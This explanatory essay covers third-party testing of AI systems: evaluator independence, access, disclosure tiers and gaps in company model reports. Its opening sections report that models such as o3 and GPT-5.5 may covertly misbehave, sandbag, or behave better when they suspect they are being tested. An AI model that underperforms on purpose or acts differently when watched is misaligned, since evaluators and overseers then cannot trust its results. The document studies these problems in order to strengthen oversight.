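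A model that notices a test may not behave differently, so researchers have tried to measure the effect. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of the model o3. Removing passages in which the model considered that it might be under evaluation raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test, which leaves the reasoning unedited, would have found little more than half of the misbehaviour that appeared when the passages were removed.

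Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 shows how this complicates a good result. Apollo tested whether the model would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, when it understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task.

That looks like strong evidence against sandbagging, but Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that the model suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples. The figure was 0% in the counterfactual samples used for comparison, which suggests that the scenario itself made the model suspect a test.

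GPT-5.5 may have scored highly because it has no tendency to sandbag, or because it recognised a test of honesty and gave the honest answers that such a test rewards. It also answered correctly in the other 48% of samples, where it showed no clear sign of suspicion. This seems to favour the first explanation but doesn't settle the question, because a model may suspect a test without showing it. Apollo cites evidence from Anthropic, which examined the internal workings of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words.

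A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether a model recognises a test. Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident that a model is honest. An honest model always passes the test. The test catches a deceptive model 80% of the time if the model believes the scenario is real, but never if the model recognises the test.

| How often a deceptive model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Reader's confidence after a pass |
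|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 83% |
| Half the time | 60% | 63% |
| Always | 100% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the reader learns nothing from the test. Repeating it would help if the model recognized the test by chance, but not if every scenario contains the same clue. The GPT-5.5 result falls between the extremes. It is reassuring about how the model behaves in scenarios like Apollo's, but rather less so about what the model would do if it were convinced the consequences were real.

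A model's suspicion that it is being tested casts less doubt on bad results than on good ones. If a model misbehaves while it thinks someone is watching, the misbehaviour still happened, although a model that thinks a scenario is a game might do things there that it wouldn't do elsewhere.

Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluators should allow for the possibility that a model understands its situation and plans accordingly. They propose using game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to check the reasoning from a test result to a claim of safety. An evaluator would ask whether a deceptive model that knew how the test worked would pass it. If so, passing can't be evidence against deception.

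Other proposals try to detect or suppress a model's recognition that it may be in a test. Apollo wants outside evaluators to see the model's full written reasoning and internal activity, and to be able to weaken the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness. Anthropic weakened these signals in two of its own models and found that some forms of misbehaviour increased. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American policy institute IAPS, notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning. It warns that developers could abandon readable reasoning under competitive pressure, and finds that outside evaluators already have too little time and access to test properly.

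A triage assistant is less likely to gain anything by deceiving its testers, but the invented case histories in a test may still differ from what patients write in ways that affect its answers. Unlike testers of rare catastrophes, the hospital can run the assistant alongside its nurses for a few months without letting its ratings influence anyone's care, then compare the ratings with what turned out to be wrong with each patient.

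## Who should do the testing and how independent they are

A hospital that runs a triage assistant alongside its nurses for a few months is well placed to judge it, because the hospital treats the patients, learns later which of them were having heart attacks, and can refuse to buy the assistant. Few other testers have all these advantages. The vendor's engineers can change the assistant but seldom meet a patient. A patient who gets a dangerous answer has a strong reason to care, but usually can't find out whether other patients got one too.

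### Comparing the testers

| Tester | Expertise | Access | What might bias the result | Power to act on a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | How the system works and where earlier versions failed | The fullest | The employer wants to release the product | Can get a fault repaired, but managers can overrule it |
| Paid contractor | Practised attackers | Whatever the contract allows | Wants the client's next contract | Reports to the client |
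| Non-profit evaluator | Particular dangers, such as models that deceive | By agreement with the developer | Needs the developer's cooperation next time | Can publish, within agreed limits |
| Government institute | Can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and hacking | By agreement in the US and UK, by law in the EU | Political pressure | Mostly advice, though the EU can impose fines |
| Open competition | Many people with different ideas | Usually what the public gets | The scoring rules | None |
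| Subject experts, such as emergency nurses | Can recognise a wrong answer | Often only the user's screen | Loyalty to whoever employs them | Little, unless their employer can refuse the product |
| People the system affects | How they would really use it, and what would hurt them | The same as any user | May overlook harms they haven't met | Complaints, lawsuits and publicity |

A company's own staff have the best access to the system they are testing, but they also face the strongest pressure to approve its release. According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told a workshop that companies usually "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Chowdhury argued that third parties can bring more depth, breadth and independence. The claims about breadth and independence seem right, but outsiders will struggle to go deeper than staff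 who have more access and time.

Non-profit evaluators avoid some of a contractor's commercial pressure, but they still depend on the companies. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download, from DeepSeek and the makers of Qwen. METR sometimes tests other models without the developer's help, but only after release. The developer of a closed model decides whether outsiders can test it while the result could still affect the launch.

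Competitions and affected people add variety to the testing, but they need technical help to turn a complaint into a finding. The mixed groups in Chang and colleagues' study had that help, because one person could recognise a bad answer and another could work out how to make the model produce it.

For the triage assistant, the work is fairly easy to divide. Nurses and patients can write the cases, because they know how people describe chest pain. An outside firm can run the cases and count the failures, and the hospital can decide whether the result is good enough. A frontier model that might help someone make a biological weapon could affect everyone, but most people have little to contribute to testing it. Virologists and government scientists can contribute much more. The public still has a claim to help decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a separate job from testing.

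### What independence consists of

A report can call its testers "independent" only because they work for a different company. A reader can learn more by asking who chose the testers, who paid them, what they could see, who controlled the text of their report, and what happened after they found something unwelcome.

Suppose the triage vendor picks the cheapest of three testing firms, pays it on delivery of the report, gives it a demonstration version of the system to test, and edits the report before the hospital sees it. The firm is legally separate, but the vendor could influence the result at every step. Fixing one step would help only a little. If a charity paid the firm instead, the testers would still see only the demonstration version.

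Most of the evidence on whether such arrangements distort reports comes from outside AI. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. That pattern suggests that payment matters, but the companies may also differ in other ways. Duflo and colleagues also ran an experiment of their own.

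### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to file a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. On paper the rules were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, a team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate.

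Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The study covered 473 factories and put about half, randomly chosen, under new rules for two years. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

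Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. The new rules cut such false reports by 80%, to about 6%. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones reduced it the most.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, the firms still reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the rules had not simply attracted more honest auditors.

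The experiment can't show which of the new rules had the most effect, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Duflo and colleagues think that each rule supports the others. Without back-checks, a factory could bribe a well-paid auditor. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. And an auditor assigned at random can't measure pollution properly for a fee that doesn't cover the cost. This reasoning is sensible, but the trial's only support for the effect of an individual rule is some non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay helped in the second year.

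### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, but AI has the same underlying conflict, since developers usually choose their testers and often pay them. The trial gives a reason to doubt that the common safeguard of paying evaluators the same whatever they find, as OpenAI does, is enough. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient.

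Back-checks would be harder to use in red-teaming. Two engineers who measure emissions from the same chimney a week apart should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests that one of them did the job badly. Disagreement between red teams is weaker evidence of bad work, because finding a weakness depends partly on luck and honest teams can easily get different results.

Assume the same invented numbers as before: half of all systems are unsound, and a careful team catches 60% of those and raises a false alarm on 10% of the rest. A second careful team would then contradict about 25% of the first team's clean reports. It would contradict about 35% of the clean reports from an evaluator that passes every system without testing anything. A regulator would need well over a hundred back-checks to tell the two evaluators apart with reasonable confidence, and METR has listed only 15 evaluation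 reports in more than three years.

The second team could check the work as well as the result. It could rerun a sample of the recorded attacks, confirm that the logs match the hours claimed, and look for obvious lines of attack that the testers ignored. These checks would quickly catch invented or careless work, but would be less effective at catching testers who worked hard on the wrong problems.

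Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the study's first year, all measuring the same list of pollutants. Few organisations can test whether a frontier model helps with biological weapons, and one that specialises in testing for deception can't simply take over from one that specialises in viruses. The factories also faced a regulator that could penalise them. Duflo and colleagues think the factories cleaned up because they expected the regulator to get more reliable reports, and it reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. More honest reports might change much less where nobody can impose a penalty.

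The comparison is closer for high-risk applications. Hundreds of vendors may sell triage or hiring tools, and an evaluator can measure some of their errors much as an engineer measures smoke. If the first evaluator reports that a triage assistant misses one heart attack in 1,000 and the true figure is one in 100, a second team that checks another 1,000 heart attacks should find about ten misses and would almost never find as few as one by chance.

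### What testers need to see

An honest tester can still miss a great deal if the company gives it too little access. The EU's Code of Practice tells developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access that could help define the term.

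| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send it requests and read its answers | Minimal information | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Also see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word | Substantial information | A large jump in ability |
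| AL3 | Examine all its internal workings and retrain it | Comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

These levels describe only what evaluators receive, whereas the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in the same month rate how much confidence a whole audit can support.

More access improves a test. An evaluator who sees the probabilities behind an answer needs fewer repeated runs to get a precise result. One who can retrain the model, or use a version without safeguards, can find abilities that refusals would otherwise hide. Information about training also helps evaluators interpret results. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in a specialised drawing language. The drawing looked impressive, but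 less so to anyone who knew that the training data might have included many similar drawings of animals.

Evaluators also need more than a few days to design new tests or correct their mistakes. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The longest evaluation period they consider is more than 20 working days.

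Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to three phrases in the Code, with "best practice" matched to the lowest level. If regulators adopted that reading, a developer could grant the least access on the scale and truthfully claim to follow best practice. Reporting the level's number instead of the phrase would be harder to misread.

Companies have reasons to be cautious about outside testers. An outsider could leak trade secrets, or use a model version without safeguards to plan an attack. A tester who works with several developers might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think that temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and similar measures from other industries could probably control these risks. METR already restricts what its own staff know. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality.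 At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved have information about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private. If they send them through the developer's servers, the developer could record them and train the next model on the answers. Bucknall and colleagues found that existing arrangements rarely protect evaluators from this. A developer could also submit a cautious version for testing and release one that complies with more requests. Giving every version a fixed serial number would help, and the number wouldn't have to reveal anything about how the model works.

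### Access is not evidence

Wide access doesn't guarantee a useful result, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) puts it. If the triage vendor let an evaluator read every conversation the assistant has had, the evaluator would see each patient's description and each rating, but not which patients turned out to have had heart attacks. Without the hospital's records, the evaluator could learn little about how many emergencies the assistant missed, even from a million conversations.

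IDinsight's *Governing AI*, which discusses systems that governments buy, argues that an independent evaluator who merely repeats a vendor's own performance figures is worse than no evaluator. That seems right where buyers would otherwise have been suspicious, because the evaluator's name makes the figures look better supported than they are.

How much access investigators have can determine what they are able to conclude. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. In September 2026 the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked why OpenAI had provided data for only a limited period to METR and to Redwood, another outside group. It also asked whether OpenAI had denied them anything they requested, and whether they had unrestricted logs for the whole operation. These questions don't establish that OpenAI withheld anything. But investigators who see only three weeks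 of logs, however complete, can't rule out something that happened in the fourth week.

Official guidance on method is still limited. In July 2026, institutes from nine countries and the EU completed a guide for third-party evaluators, which UK AISI describes as the first best-practice guidance from their network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators decide what to measure before they start, record every change to a test, and compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. These practices would improve a red-team exercise, but the guide expressly excludes red-teaming, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results. A new evaluator can use it to run a benchmark properly, but it doesn't explain how to judge whether a red team tried hard enough.

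### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could see what happens before and between releases. By September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies had publicly supported the idea. More than 100 researchers and other specialists then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that sets out five conditions for making these arrangements credible.

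The first condition is that evaluators be independent of the company, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The company should not own them, have other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings. Second, each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. Third, evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Fourth, companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Fifth, evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff, except to customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

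The letter gives AEF-1, an existing standard for outside evaluations, as an example of how to turn such conditions into fixed terms. Its early adopters include METR and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Charnock and colleagues quote the standard's "minimum operating conditions", which include "sufficient technical access" for whatever the evaluator is assessing, but point out that it doesn't specify which kinds of access are necessary in which cases. A company and an evaluator could therefore both cite AEF-1 and still disagree about what access is sufficient.

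METR's terms show how much access and independence outside testers can already get. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models that they used internally and read those models' written reasoning. According to METR's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public version. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier companies' employees. It does use large amounts of free computing on the companies' models, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

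| Part of independence | The AI Evaluator Forum's letter | METR's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The company, which should take in several | The company agrees to take part |
| Who pays | Anyone, if payment doesn't depend on the findings and the company has no other significant stake | Donors and public bodies, though companies provide free use of their models |
| What the evaluator can see | What senior staff doing similar work can see | In early 2026, internal models, their written reasoning and some non-public evidence |
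| Who controls the text | The evaluator, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details | METR, though companies approve the release of their non-public evidence |
| What happens after an unwelcome finding | Protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues | METR keeps its funding, but could lose access next time |

The largest gap in the letter is that it lets the company choose its evaluators, whereas in the Gujarat trial the researchers took that choice away from the factories. A developer could meet all five conditions and still pick the organisations whose methods are least likely to embarrass it. Requiring several evaluators makes this harder, especially if they publish their disagreements. But the trial gives no evidence that the other reforms would work as well without outside assignment.

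Embedded evaluators may also lose their impartiality, a problem that short tests largely avoid. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Better incentives did make auditors more truthful in the trial, which is somewhat reassuring, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory. An embedded evaluator may spend years alongside the people whose work it judges. Rotating evaluators every few years therefore seems prudent, even though each newcomer would take months to learn how the company works.

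Many of the signatories lead evaluation organisations that would gain work from the proposal. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have no such obvious interest. The letter also describes embedding as a complement to wider oversight, including access for independent researchers. METR was similarly cautious about its role in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which said that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

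### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees to answer their questions. In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how safe it is for employees to do so. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

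OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not publicly described what each person did.

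The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared the company might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

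The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to discipline someone for sharing too much, even with a trusted evaluator, and METR's own rules show how sensitive such information can be. OpenAI's critics can reasonably say that a company could use the same rules to remove people whose frankness it dislikes. The written policy on what Korbak could tell METR, and a record of what he did tell it, would resolve much of his case but little of Wang's, which seems to concern something else.

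Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions. In a letter published about two weeks before news of the dismissals, the AI Evaluator Forum asked for candid conversations with staff, but the letter's condition on retaliation protects only the evaluators. Companies could protect staff too by setting written rules on what an evaluator's contact may share, and by having someone outside management review any dismissal over such sharing before it takes effect. A company that had acted properly could then point to a judgement other than its own.

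### Who accredits the auditors

Under the White House Accord, six companies must hire external auditors by the end of 2026. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells accredited assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave these questions open. A company could therefore hire the firm that helped design its safety controls to audit them.

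Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their business relationships, and have their work independently reviewed. She also argues that no single profession has all the necessary skills. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while accountants and similar professionals know how to examine a company's controls and records. One new scheme combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

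Financial auditing shows that accreditation can leave auditors dependent on the companies they audit. In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, the US Congress put the auditors of public companies under a non-profit body that decides who may audit and can investigate and fine auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

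Gujarat is an even clearer warning, because every auditor who filed a false report there held a certificate. Certification had established that they could measure pollution, but it gave them no reason to report what they measured. The regulator could already withdraw certificates, but it had no routine way of finding out who deserved to lose one. An accreditor for AI evaluators would therefore need its own staff and access to repeat some of their work. A government licence would have the same weakness as Gujarat's certificates if officials only read the applications.

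Hospitals could try something like the Gujarat scheme without waiting for a law. A group of them could pay into a common fund, assign each triage vendor an evaluator at random, and hire a second team to repeat a fifth of the measurements. They would have to agree on what to measure and share enough patient records to measure it. A vendor could refuse to take part, but would then have to explain why to every hospital in the group.

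## What should be published, when and to whom

Suppose an evaluator finds that the triage assistant often rates a heart attack "not urgent" when the patient mentions a heavy meal. Nurses at every hospital that uses the assistant need to know this straight away. But if the evaluator publishes all its test cases, the vendor can train the next version on them, and that version may then pass the same test without doing any better with real patients.

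Publishing red-teaming findings on a frontier model can do more direct harm, because a prompt that gets past a filter on weapons questions will work for anyone who copies it. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, such as how they trained the model. But readers have little basis for judging a result if they can't find out who tested the model, for how long and with what access.

These reasons for secrecy apply more to some systems than to others. Few people want to make a triage assistant miss heart attacks, and patients can exaggerate their symptoms to be seen sooner without reading a technical report. The better reasons for withholding part of a triage test are to protect patients' privacy and to allow the cases to be reused in later tests. Neither would justify a vendor hiding how many heart attacks its product missed.

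### Full reports, summaries and tiers

Full publication lets outsiders find mistakes that the testers overlooked. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some of the "harmful" requests used in an earlier study broke no company's policy. They could discover this only because the study had released all 160 requests. They could not have found the error from a summary that gave only the success rate.

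A summary is safer to release and easier to use, since a hospital's board won't read 1,500 attack transcripts. California's law requires little more than a summary from frontier developers. But the company decides what goes into the summary, and readers can't check what it left out.

Reporting tiers are an attempt to get some of the benefits of both publishing results and restricting access to them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes three tiers for tests of whether a model could help someone cause a biological disaster.

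| Who sees it | What they see |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The research question, general methods, testers' expertise and limitations, and usually the model's name, sample tasks and main findings |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | The full account of the feared attack, detailed methods and results, and how testers improved the model's performance |
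| Those who need it to make decisions, such as the developer and sometimes security agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets |

Details of a vulnerability can go to a wider audience once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Without the time limit, a developer could keep a finding secret indefinitely by saying, truthfully, that its repair was incomplete. After 12 months, though, many customers will have moved to a newer model, and the report will mainly help them judge whether the developer was honest about the old one.

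Many of the experts whom the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation techniques, the methods used to improve a model's performance, but there wasn't enough agreement to put these in the public tier. The Forum suggests that developers might publish the number of hours spent on elicitation and the general approach. That seems a good compromise, since readers could use the hours to spot a half-hearted test without learning how to run a better one.

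A bigger problem is that the tier can depend on the result. The Forum would normally name the model, but not if the test revealed a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Withholding the name is sensible in any single case, but over many cases the public would learn the names of models that did well and not of some that did badly.

Some experts would demand more openness about testing when a developer claims that a model can't do something dangerous. Outsiders need the details of the test to check the claim, and if the claim is true, those details give attackers little to exploit. The argument is weaker when a developer claims that safeguards will hold, because the model may be dangerous without them and a full account of the test could help someone get past them.

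Governments already receive more information than the public does. Under the EU's Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the AI Office must respect the confidentiality of what developers send it. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with their foreign counterparts, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. A hospital benefits from these arrangements only if the officials who see the evidence notice when a test is poor and act.

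### Telling the company first

Software security has a routine, called coordinated disclosure, for publishing dangerous findings. Suppose a researcher discovers that anyone can open a hospital's patient records by changing a web address.

1. The researcher confirms the flaw, copying no more data than necessary, and reports it privately to the software's maker.
2. The maker reproduces the flaw and decides how serious it is.
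3. The two agree on a publication date, often about 90 days away.
4. The maker writes a patch. If other companies use the same faulty component, a coordinator warns them so that they can prepare patches too.
5. The maker releases the patch, and both sides publish an account of the flaw so that customers know to install it.

If the maker ignores the report, the researcher can publish anyway at the deadline, which gives the maker a reason to act.

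This routine depends on having someone to tell and a patch to wait for, but AI flaws often lack one or both. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop where Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, compared how flaws are disclosed in software and in AI. His earlier job testing software had rules on whom to tell and when, but for AI flaws the procedure was to write a paper and put it online. If other companies used the flawed model in their own products, it wasn't clear whether to tell the developer, those companies or both.

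Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point out that a flaw in one system is often present in similar systems, including those from other developers. A researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed, but telling all of them means that many more people know about the attack before anyone has a defence.

The fix may also be partial. Suppose a developer retrains its model and lowers an attack's success rate from 50% to 1%. Someone willing to keep trying will probably still get through, so it is unclear whether the flaw is fixed and the researcher can publish. If people have already downloaded the model, a fix won't reach their copies unless they choose to replace them.

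Some specialists at the workshop saw less of a difference. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, considered finding AI vulnerabilities very similar to finding software vulnerabilities. Lauren McIlvenny, of an AI security response team at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the AI vulnerabilities she had seen. These views are compatible with Carlini's. Coordinated disclosure would have worked well for the outdated video component that Microsoft's red team found, but it works badly for a jailbreak that affects five companies' models.

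### A standard form and somewhere to send it

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper summarised by Longpre and Appel, proposes a standard format for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for testers, wider bounties and a central body to pass reports on. Its 34 authors include specialists in machine learning, law and security.

A nurse reporting the heavy-meal failure on the standard form would give the product, the date, the wording that caused the failure, how to reproduce it and which of the vendor's policies it broke. Tags would help the vendor decide what to fix first. For a flaw in a model's answers, the form also recommends stating how often it appears, such as 40 times in 200 attempts, which would make the report far more useful than a single screenshot.

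Companies' terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which could be read broadly enough to cover ordinary testing. Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company would commit not to take legal action against testers unless it had evidence that they had broken its published rules for research. Companies would also extend their bounties, which often cover only security flaws, to safety problems such as dangerous medical advice.

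A central Disclosure Coordination Center would identify everyone affected by a flaw and send them the report. A nurse reporting a flaw in a triage assistant wouldn't need to know whose model it used or which other products shared that model. But the center would need excellent security, because it would hold a large collection of attacks that still worked.

The safe harbour has made the most visible progress. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models (large models that others build on) offered outside testers comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support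 the researcher if someone else does. Adoption is voluntary, so the framework doesn't protect people who test the systems of companies that decline.

In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Someone who sends a hiring program hundreds of invented CVs to test it for discrimination may not be doing "security" research.

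Developers have partly adopted some of the other ideas. Anthropic has paid bounties for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI takes applications from researchers who study safety and misuse. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing, but it also tells them not to reveal a vulnerability to any third party without notice from the company. Read strictly, that rule could stop a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same flaw.

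The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, which could help large developers warn one another. It doesn't give a nurse or an independent researcher anywhere to send a report. There still seems to be no single centre where everyone affected can send reports, and no reporting form that all developers accept.

### What companies' reports leave out

Frontier developers usually publish a model report, also called a system card, when they release a new model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed available. This version of STREAM covers benchmarks but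 not red-teaming, though readers of a red-team report need much of the same information.

At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. Individual reports did much worse. On their best-documented tests, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. Each report included useful details that the others lacked, so all three companies could have improved their reports by copying one another.

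The omissions could change how a reader understood the results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, and this comparison showed steady improvement. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

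OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI had asked the models to choose one correct answer. When the test's makers later required them to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave a sample question or a full account of elicitation, and none specified what result would have proved its conclusions wrong. The last omission is the most serious, because some of the results looked alarming. On three of OpenAI's four biology tests, o3 matched or beat human experts, and on the fourth it was approaching the maximum useful score. OpenAI judged that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but it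 didn't explain what score would have led it to conclude that they already could.

The other two companies left similar gaps. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini didn't yet reliably help with the hardest steps, but didn't say what evidence would have changed that conclusion. Anthropic set thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which ones it had used to decide that Claude Sonnet 4 could have weaker safeguards than Claude Opus 4. Their conclusions may have been right, but the published evidence mostly didn't support them, because readers couldn't follow the reasoning from the scores to the judgement.

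Missing details about elicitation can hide even larger differences. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills with one attempt per task, and about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. On part of the same kind of test, Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while METR had already obtained 0.51 from an older version. Anthropic fairly cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but that doesn't explain the gap.

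In the companies' defence, they wrote these reports before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before settling the scores. STREAM also deals with security concerns in a practical way, by letting a developer get credit for a sensitive detail it leaves out if a third party confirms it.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) looked at more reports in less depth. They scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information on a subject, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. They judged only what the reports disclosed, so a report that explained why nobody had reviewed its methods could score 2 for review.

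| Subject | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
| How someone chose and paid them | 0.15 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports contained nothing on access and resources, and 17 contained nothing on how the evaluators were chosen or paid. The 17 included all seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute, so outside evaluators disclosed no more than developers did on the subject most relevant to their independence. METR has since described its funding in detail elsewhere, but this information should be in the reports themselves.

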